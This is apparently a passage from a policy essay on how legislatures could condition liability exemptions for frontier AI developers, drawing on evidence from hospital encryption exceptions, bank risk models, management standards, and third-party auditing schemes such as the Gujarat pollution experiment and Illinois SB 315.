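The widest exceptions applied even if the thief also had the key. In August 2006, someone stole a laptop from a nurse's car at Troy Beaumont Hospital in the Detroit area. It held the encrypted records of 28,400 patients, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Under one of these exceptions, a hospital in that position would not have had to tell its patients.

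*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) tested whether encryption reduced the number of publicised breaches at 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. An annual industry survey asked each hospital whether it used encryption, and volunteers compiled the breach records by searching the news and filing freedom of information requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised breach.

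Hospitals with encryption had more breaches. After Miller and Tucker allowed for each hospital's size, finances and other software, the difference was 0.4 percentage points a year. This comparison could mislead, because a hospital with unusually valuable data might be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose it.

To deal with this, Miller and Tucker needed a factor that led hospitals to encrypt but had no other connection with breaches. They used the state exceptions, which legislators had written mainly for banks and shops. The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the breach law to 52% after it in states with a blanket exception, but only from 50% to 54% in states whose breach laws had no blanket exception. They then estimated two equations together, one for whether a hospital encrypted and one for whether it had a breach, and let the exception affect only the first.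 On this estimate, encryption *raised* the yearly chance of a publicised breach by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.9.

The exemption changed what hospitals did, but publicised losses didn't fall. In the simple comparison, the extra breaches came from fraud, often by insiders, and from lost equipment, with no significant change in theft. In the two-equation model, only the increase in fraud remained statistically significant. Miller and Tucker suggest, without direct evidence, that staff took less care of laptops they believed were safe and that hospitals relaxed their controls on who could see the data. They also suggest that hospitals that encrypt to gain a legal benefit may do it less thoroughly than those that want to protect their data. This last possibility matters most for AI because it could apply to any technique a legislature rewards.

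Miller and Tucker ran several checks:

- Before the breach laws passed, hospitals in the states that later adopted them had about the same rate of publicised breaches as hospitals elsewhere (1.6% against 1.9%).
- Some states left hospitals out of their breach laws. There, an encryption exception brought no extra growth in hospital encryption, which suggests that the exception itself explains the growth elsewhere.
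- Breach laws can make breaches easier to discover. When Miller and Tucker dropped 39 observations that came from official state databases, the estimate fell only to 1.2 points.
- An exception should reduce the number of reported breaches, because it lets hospitals keep quiet. The data showed the opposite.

The study still has serious limits. It counts publicised losses rather than harm, so a lost laptop whose data nobody could read counts as much as one that led to identity theft. The survey didn't cover how much of its data each hospital encrypted. Breaches were also rare, and only about 64 of the 17,300 yearly observations involved fraud. In an earlier version, a simpler linear model gave effects that Miller and Tucker call "implausibly large", so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. The study is decent evidence that the exceptions did not reduce publicised breaches,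 but much weaker evidence that encryption causes fraud.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Tennessee Gives Businesses 45 Days for Data Breach Notice* (2016) reported that an amendment had eliminated the state's exception for encrypted data, although WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, argued that the main exception had survived. A year later the legislature wrote the exception back in. Butler Snow's *Tennessee Legislature Amends Data Breach Laws* (2017) explains that the new version covers only data encrypted to a federal standard, FIPS 140-2, and doesn't apply if the key leaks too. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary noted that no other state's breach law cited the standard.

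The restored exception is better than the original, which covered all encrypted data whether or not the thief had the key. Weak encryption no longer qualifies, and neither does a loss like the one at Troy Beaumont. But encryption doesn't stop a dishonest employee who is entitled to see the data from misusing them. NIST has also since replaced the federal standard, FIPS 140-2, with FIPS 140-3, so a condition tied to one numbered standard can end up referring to a retired one.

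A clause on chemical-misuse filters could follow Tennessee's rule about keys. The exemption would be suspended while the developer knew of a way around the filter and had not fixed it. On its own, that would give the developer a reason not to look for weaknesses, so the clause would also have to require regular attempts to break the filter.

### Requiring a measured result: banks' own risk models

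Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses when borrowers default. Under the older international rules, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one. The Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate a borrower's chance of default, if its supervisor approved them, and hold less capital against the loan when the estimate was lower.

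To get approval, a bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined each model before it could affect the bank's capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks, of which only 45 applied for approval.

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. One bank's estimate already determined its required capital, and the other's did not yet. In the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

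The default estimates used to set capital requirements were also too low. From 2008 to 2012 they averaged 1.8%, while the actual default rate on those loans was between 2.1% and 3.0% every year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. Yet they charged more interest on these supposedly safer loans (8.8% on average, against 7.9% on loans still under the old rules), so they seem to have had some idea of the real risk.

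The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital, as with loans from banks that had little capital to spare. Behn and colleagues do not describe this as fraud. Banks did not cut their estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new system. The problem arose in new lending, where estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A condition that depends on a measurement can therefore fail even if no one lies outright.

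On the other side, Cucinelli, Di Battista and colleagues (2018), in *Credit risk in European banks*, compared 177 western European banks from 2008 to 2015 and found that using approved models reduced a bank's ratio of bad loans by 11%, other things being equal. They argue that the work needed for approval made banks better at managing risk. But only 23 of the 177 banks switched during the study, and banks chose whether to apply. The statistical correction for that choice assumes that a bank's size affects its chance of approval but not its bad loans.

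Both findings could be right. In the German data, the approved models were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low overall. Seeking approval may have taught banks to rank risks properly, while the reward for low estimates pushed them all down. A drafter could try to keep the benefit by rewarding a firm for having a good test, whatever its score, or by limiting the reward for a good score. The later Basel III rules limit the reward. Once they fully apply, a bank's own models cannot bring its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital, below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

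Frontier AI is a harder case. German supervisors had thousands of loans and learned within a year which borrowers had defaulted, but a developer testing for chemical misuse is predicting an outcome it hopes will never happen. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, gives sample wording for a measured standard. In its hypothetical bill, a model would count as dangerous if it raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% compared with having only the internet. The duties would start once an automated test could identify such models for at most $10,000 per model, missing no more than 1% of the dangerous ones.

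The figures are placeholders, but a measured standard such as the 1% limit can need a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to try it on 299 independent dangerous models and miss none, and there are not that many. The regulator could build weaker stand-ins, but would then have to argue that the test works equally well on models that are actually dangerous.

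A developer could also score well by running a weak test, as under the early drafts of SB 1047. It could, for example, give its testers too little time or test an early version of the model. The drafter should at least require the test to be run on the version that goes on sale, and should let someone other than the developer pick the questions.

### Requiring a published plan

With a published plan, the developer writes its own standard and must legally follow it. This uses developers' greater technical knowledge and lets outsiders compare different developers' promises.

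A developer can promise little in its plan, and it can also change the plan when it becomes inconvenient. California's SB 53 allows such changes, provided the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company might reasonably want that freedom, but if its exemption depended only on following its plan, it could lower its precautions to match its least careful competitor and still keep the exemption.

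A drafter can deal with much of this by specifying what the plan must contain and which version applies. For each named danger, the plan would have to state the test, the failing score and what the developer will do if the model fails. The version on file when testing starts would govern that model, and later changes would apply only to the next one. US change plans for medical software work similarly, except that a regulator has to approve the score.

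### Requiring a management process

Most AI provisions that refer to an existing standard cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Both describe how an organisation should manage AI risks but set no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

NIST published its framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. It sets out 72 desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST did not write it to be pass-or-fail. It warns that the suggested actions are not a checklist, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. One outcome is that the organisation shows that a system's remaining risk is within the organisation's own tolerance, which a developer can do by setting a high tolerance. Another is that the organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. A developer could satisfy that item by recording that it had no way to measure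 chemical misuse.

The generative AI profile that Texas refers to in its defence is more specific. NIST issued it in July 2024. It lists 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, and a little over 200 suggested actions, from which an organisation is meant to pick the ones that suit it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is different because it was written for certification. It lists what an organisation "shall" do, such as assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them and audit itself, and an outside auditor can find that it failed. An annex lists 38 controls, but the organisation may leave some out if it explains why. The auditor certifies the management system, not any model, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one accepts ten times as much risk as the other. Some developers would also have little to do to qualify,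 such as Anthropic, which announced in January 2025 that it had the certificate.

#### What "substantially comply" would mean

American courts generally say that someone has substantially complied with a rule if they met its essential requirements and their lapses didn't defeat its purpose. That test can work for ISO/IEC 42001. A developer that held its internal audit a month late has probably substantially complied, but one that never assessed its risks has not.

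It works badly for NIST's documents, because they contain no requirements to fall short of. If a court counted suggested actions, a developer that carried out 190 of 200 would score 95%, even if the ten it skipped included every test for chemical weapons. The court could instead ask whether the developer had managed its risks sensibly given the framework's purpose, but that is close to asking whether it took reasonable care, which is the question the exemption was supposed to settle in advance.

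A drafter who uses the NIST profile should therefore list the actions a developer must complete whatever else it does, and apply "substantially" only to the rest.

### When courts accept the form of compliance

Even a well-chosen process may lose its value once judges and regulators get used to seeing it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed this argument by studying employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination but said little about what an employer should do to comply. Personnel departments responded with written policies, training and complaint procedures, which spread from firm to firm as good practice. Judges then began to treat these as evidence that an employer didn't discriminate, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates end up defining what it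 means.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that this kind of deference became more common over time. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave complaint procedures a formal role in cases where a supervisor harasses an employee but does not take a step such as dismissing or demoting her. The employer has a defence if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and she unreasonably failed to use the procedure. An employee who stays silent because she expects retaliation can lose her case if the judge looks only at whether a procedure existed.

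Court opinions are imperfect evidence of what happens in workplaces. Employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, and some of the procedures may have improved. The study shows that judges gave more weight to structures without examining them, but it can't show how much discrimination occurred at the firms that had those structures.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, extended the argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021), for which he interviewed people who work in technology companies. He describes firms that appoint privacy officers, complete impact assessments and buy software to document these efforts, while their engineers keep designing products that collect as much data as before. He argues that regulators too readily accept the documents as compliance. His interviews show convincingly how this can happen, but they don't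 measure how often it does.

AI law has the features that worried Edelman. Its duties are vague, and the large developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them. A judge deciding whether a developer's programme was reasonable will naturally compare it with what other developers do.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that a legislature should consider process rules when firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all and the regulator can't easily measure the result. Both conditions broadly hold for frontier AI. Food safety regulation uses process rules that require each plant to work out where contamination could get in and monitor those points.

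Some evidence suggests that planning alone can help. In a 2007 study of about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, Lori Bennear examined states that required plants to draw up plans for reducing pollution, generally without requiring them to carry the plans out. Reported toxic releases fell further at those plants than at plants elsewhere, but the effect lasted only about six years. The plants reported their own releases, which weakens the finding. Planning was also mandatory, so the study doesn't show whether it is worth giving up a legal protection in exchange for planning.

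Edelman's objection is stronger against exemptions than against mandates, because when a firm gets a liability shield for an empty process, injured people also lose their claims. Until good tests for chemical misuse exist, following a process is a reasonable condition for a small benefit, such as fewer routine requests for information, but a poor basis for immunity.

### When AI writes the compliance documents

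A process condition produces a lot of documents, which AI can now write with little effort. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the real work too, including testing a model for dangerous abilities, attacking it to find flaws, writing transparency reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators. But AI can't physically guard a data centre or shorten a mandatory six-month wait.

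Whether this helps depends on which costs fall. In the earlier example, real compliance cost 10, paper compliance cost 2 and the exemption was worth 12. Suppose 8 of the 10 was for testing and fixing the model and 2 was for documents, and that a firm caught faking loses only the exemption.

| | Before AI | AI writes the documents | AI also does much of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of real compliance | 10 | 8.2 | 5 |
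| Cost of paper compliance | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of catching paper compliance | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Gain from real compliance | 2 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Gain from paper compliance | 1.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Cheaper writing lowers the cost of honest compliance and the cost of faking by the same amount, so a firm still saves 8 by faking. But it also makes fakes harder to detect. A thin or generic safety report used to be a warning sign, but AI can write a long and specific one about tests that nobody ran. If the chance of catching a fake falls from 70% to 50%, faking becomes the better choice for the firm. Cheaper testing reduces the saving from 8 to 4.8, which makes honesty the better choice again even if the chance of detection stays at 50%.

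Narrative reports are now poor evidence of effort. A drafter can ask for evidence of work that AI makes easier to do, such as complete test records and a working copy of the test that a checker can rerun. Regulators can also use AI, for example to compare a report with the underlying records, but only if the condition requires the firm to keep those records.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose exemptions for firms that properly use an approved compliance tool. The benefit could be fewer inspections, a rebuttable presumption of compliance or even conclusive proof of reasonable care. They would deny the benefit to a firm that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. The idea is promising for a tool that tests the model itself. If the tool drafts reports from whatever the firm enters, the regulator would have to discover any missing information on its own, so conclusive proof would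 be far too generous.

### Five questions for a proposed condition

1. **What is the cheapest way to satisfy the words, and would it lower the risk?** The drafter should imagine a firm that wants the exemption and nothing else. If it could qualify with a document that AI can write in an afternoon, the condition needs an action as well.
2. **Would two checkers with the same records reach the same answer?** They probably would if the condition names a test, a model version and a score. Words like "appropriate" and "substantially" invite disagreement.
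3. **Can the firm choose or change the yardstick once it knows how it will score?** German banks built the models that set their own capital. A firm should file its plan before testing starts, and preferably someone else should choose the test.
4. **What accident could happen to a firm that still qualifies?** With the blanket encryption exceptions, it was the theft of a laptop along with its password. If the drafter can name such an accident, the exemption shouldn't cover it.
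5. **When will the condition go out of date, and what happens then?** If the law names a standard, it should say who updates the reference and when the exemption lapses if nobody does.

Suppose a bill protects a developer from lawsuits over misuse if the developer does three things before release: runs the chemical-misuse test in its filed plan on the version it will release, scores below the filed limit, and keeps the full record. These conditions require the developer to act, and two checkers could agree on whether it met them. But the developer chose the test and the limit itself, so the bill should give that choice to a public body. The protection would also apply if the model helped someone make a biological weapon, which the test doesn't cover. Limiting the protection to lawsuits over chemical weapons would fix that, and having it expire after two years would force the legislature to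 review the test.

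## Choosing who checks, and who pays them

However well a condition is written, someone has to confirm that the firm met it. In most AI laws and proposals, the firm chooses and pays a private auditor or certifier to do this. The checker has a reason to be lenient, because a firm that fails its audit can hire someone else next year. An exemption makes passing worth more to the firm, which gives the checker even more reason to be lenient.

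Suppose a firm would have to spend 50 to meet a standard, while false paperwork would cost it 2. If the exemption is worth 12, real compliance isn't worth the cost, but the firm would pay an auditor up to 10 for a false pass. If the legislature makes the exemption worth 40, the firm would pay up to 38. The payment could be a generous fee or a consulting contract rather than a bribe.

The auditor also expects to earn 5 from keeping the client. If someone re-checks 20% of audits and recognises every false pass, honesty is more profitable than lying only if an auditor caught lying loses more than (10 + 5) ÷ 0.2 = 75. With the more valuable exemption, the loss must exceed (38 + 5) ÷ 0.2 = 215, which may be more than a small audit firm owns. The chance of catching paper compliance, which was fixed in the earlier model, therefore depends partly on the auditor's finances.

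### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the scheme had sensible safeguards: audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report.

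The safeguards didn't work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Working with the board, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new terms for 2009 and 2010:

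- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

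The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers re-measured a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

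Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore cannot explain the fall in false reports.

Plants under the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% fall. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, and the fall in air pollution alone was not statistically significant.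 Part of the difference also comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

Truthful audits reduced pollution because the board acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. A regulator that does nothing with an accurate report on an AI developer should expect a smaller effect, or none.

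The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that assigned auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that pay mattered, but this is weaker evidence because the bonuses started for all of those auditors at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no re-checks, and an auditor known for leniency would still win more business without random assignment.

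Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. But four years later, nobody was repeating the auditors' measurements on site, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which supported the study. Officials were reading the reports themselves instead. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that money, staff and the influence of existing auditors may have played a part. Two other Indian states looked at the reform but made no changes.

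Re-checks cost money every year and embarrass the people they catch, so they are easy to drop. A drafter who wants them should put the percentage to be re-checked and the source of funds in the statute.

### Three failures of paid checkers

#### Credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American rules treated highly rated bonds more leniently, for instance by letting a bank or insurer hold less capital against them. The company issuing the bond usually chose and paid the rating agency, so it was buying a certificate that led to lighter regulation.

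Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris modelled the effect on the agency in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). In their model, the agency decides how hard to investigate and what to report. A good rating is valuable to the issuer because it informs investors, and the lighter rules that come with it add to that value.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, 60 of 100 issuers are sound, and investigating each issuer costs the agency 1. A good rating from an honest agency is worth 5 to a sound issuer as information, plus *y* as regulatory relief. If the agency can charge the full value, it earns 60 × (5 + *y*) − 100, or 200 + 60*y*, by investigating every issuer and passing only the sound ones. If it instead passes everyone without investigating, investors learn nothing from its ratings, but all 100 issuers still pay *y* for the relief, so it earns 100*y*. Passing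 everyone is more profitable when *y* is above 5.

In this model, investors know that the ratings carry no information, but issuers keep buying them because the law still rewards them. In the full model, a small regulatory advantage can make ratings either more or less informative, but a large enough one stops the agency from investigating. The same could happen with a safety certificate that protects AI developers from lawsuits. Developers would still want it even if customers learned to ignore it.

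In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan estimated what a credit rating's legal effect was worth. In February 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let ratings from a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, count under its rules. Investors could already see those ratings, so the decision changed only their legal effect. Over the following year, borrowing costs fell by about 0.39 percentage points for companies that Dominion rated one notch higher than the other recognised agencies did.

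That is a large reward for one notch, but it doesn't show that Dominion lowered its standards. A 2018 study by Patrick Behr, Kisgen and Jérôme Taillard gives stronger evidence of lowered standards. Among companies with the same Moody's rating, those rated after the SEC gave the main agencies special status in 1975 were more likely to default than those rated before. The economy also changed in those years, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

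#### Privacy seals and children's apps

TRUSTe sold websites a seal showing that it had approved their privacy policies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million popular ones. A security company's tests for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems marked 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest.

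The seal probably attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse. Such sites have more to gain from looking respectable than famous ones do, and TRUSTe's standards were low enough to let them in. The comparison is also a little unfair to TRUSTe, because a site can send spam while keeping to its privacy policy. But TRUSTe's own complaint records support Edelman's view. None of the more than 3,400 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to revoke a seal, inspect a member on site or require a change.

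TRUSTe was a non-profit at the time, but its income still came from the sites it certified, so requiring checkers to be non-profit would not remove the conflict of interest. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual re-check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

US children's-privacy law offers companies more than the seal did, which was mainly a better image. The FTC can approve private programmes under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and a website or app that follows an approved programme's guidelines is deemed to comply with the federal rule. In most cases it then answers to the programme instead of the FTC. The programmes depend on fees from the companies they are supposed to discipline.

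TRUSTe also ran one of these programmes, and in 2017 it paid $100,000 to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it had not properly checked children's sites for other companies' tracking software. Aristotle International ran another, which the FTC had approved in 2012. In January 2021, FTC staff warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members enough. Aristotle withdrew in June, and the FTC took it off the approved list in August. The FTC's oversight worked in the end, but by then Aristotle's members had been deemed compliant for up to nine years under a programme that may not have monitored them enough.

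The FTC tightened the rules in 2025. Programmes must now publish lists of their members. They must also give the FTC copies of complaints, details of disciplinary action and a description of their business model, including any other services they sell to members. Every three years, they must describe the technology they use for checking. These reports should make it easier to notice a programme that never disciplines anybody. However, companies still choose and pay their programme, and the changes don't require the FTC to test a sample of members' apps itself.

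#### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with the EU's CE mark. It had hired a German assessor, TÜV Rheinland, to examine its quality system and design files. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

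The EU Court of Justice described the assessor's work in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), which began with a German patient's claim for damages. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland.

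The court held that EU law did not generally require an assessor to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. The assessor had to do more only if there was evidence that a device might break the rules. An assessor that looked only at documents and announced its visits was unlikely to find such evidence.

TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. If so, assigning PIP a random assessor paid from a pool would have changed little, because an independent assessor following the same routine would have seen the same files. EU rules now require a surprise visit to device makers at least once every five years. The equivalent for AI is to let the auditor rerun some of the developer's tests on the released model and compare the developer's computing logs with the tests it says it ran.

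### Who will check AI developers

#### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 is a mandate, not an exemption, but it has the most detailed audit rule for frontier AI in American law. Starting in 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year.

The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that had broken them. Some summaries suggest a broader scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

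Section 10 also lets the developer decide what counts as dangerous. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which has the same audit wording, the framework must describe the developer's own thresholds for catastrophic risk and its safeguards. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to say whether the thresholds are sensible or the model is safe. In the gas case, the auditor should notice that the developer skipped a test it had promised, though perhaps only months after the model's release.

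The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. This is far more than TÜV Rheinland looked at. But the developer can make the auditor work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which would make the audit hard to re-check later. The text also refers to "materials" and doesn't mention staff interviews or direct tests of the model.

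Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy and can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets and security details. The attorney general probably couldn't judge an auditor's work from a copy that the auditor's client has edited. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits or enforcement cases, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. A developer that takes this warning seriously will prefer an auditor who writes cautiously.

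The Act bans payment that depends on the audit's result and bans either side from having a financial interest in the other, but it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a "financial interest". Nobody re-checks the audit, and the Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. It also doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep a client, though even Gujarat's old scheme did.

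This may be tolerable while little depends on the audit's result. Levi and colleagues give the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which limits what a false pass can be worth. If a legislature later gave developers with a clean audit immunity from lawsuits over a $1 billion disaster, a false pass would be worth much more, but the auditor would still be working under the same rules.

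#### Auditors under the White House accord

Some outside auditors will start sooner. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed voluntary commitments with the US government on 29 September 2026. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

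Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, before the control standards and board reviews are due in January. An auditor hired that early may have to negotiate with its client over what it will examine.

Because the accord is voluntary, weak audits have not reduced the public's legal protection so far. That could change if a later law accepts these auditors' reports as proof of compliance because the reports already exist.

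#### Licensed certifiers

Under Dean Ball's proposal, the government could withdraw a certifier's licence, but developers would still choose and pay the certifiers. The children's-privacy programmes are a close precedent, because they too need government approval and can lose it.

The FTC's experience with Aristotle suggests that threatening to withdraw a checker's approval works slowly when the government depends on the checker's own reports. An AI certificate would be worth far more to a developer than approval of a children's app, so certifiers would be under more pressure to grant one. Verification under California's SB 813 is worth much less, because the enacted law gives no immunity.

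#### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling readers how far they can trust an audit. Many of its several dozen contributors come from organisations that evaluate AI systems, and some come from organisations that might sell audits. The contributors include Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about shielding developers from liability, though contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

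Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the whole company. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

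An AI developer that behaved like PIP could therefore pass any audit now available. A drafter can still use the scale by setting a minimum level in the condition and requiring a higher level for a larger reward.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. They call for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors, standard contract terms to stop developers from seeking out a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American company auditors since 2002, would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

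The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Emissions, measured at the plant | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Nobody |
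| White House accord | Company | Company, presumably | Unclear before the control standards | None apparent |
| Ball's licensed certifiers | Developer | Developer | Whatever the certifier requires | Government, by supervising certifiers |
| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, with limits on shopping | Developer, until a better model exists | Depends on the level; can include model internals and staff interviews | Proposed "auditor of auditors" |

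### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, a more ambitious use of private checkers. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to buy the services of one. Competition might lead the regulators to invent better tests faster than a government agency could, but it might also lead them to be lenient in order to win customers.

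*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates such a market with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good testing tools, and a regulator without them never catches an unsafe company. The companies race to release a new capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it sees that its regulator has good tools. Over time, companies and regulators copy whichever strategies earn the most.

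The simulation compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" goes to a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Bounties for catching violations stop working once they lead companies to behave safely. Suppose good detection tools cost a regulator 1 and the bounty is 2. Companies see that the regulator has the tools and behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. It then gives up the tools, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

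With a vigilant payment, the same regulator earns 2 − 1 = 1 even though it catches nobody. A regulator without tools saves the cost of 1, but its companies cut corners, and it loses the payment of 2 whenever the government finds out. If the government finds out half the time, this regulator also expects to earn 1. Good tools therefore earn a regulator more only if the government discovers more than half of what regulators without them miss. In general, that share has to exceed the cost of the tools divided by the payment.

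This arithmetic is much simpler than the simulation, but it helps explain why Bova and colleagues say that a government using private regulators must keep its own strong monitoring capacity. Raising the payment to 5 would reduce the necessary share to 20%, but they warn that generous payments can lead regulators to slow companies down even when the risks are low.

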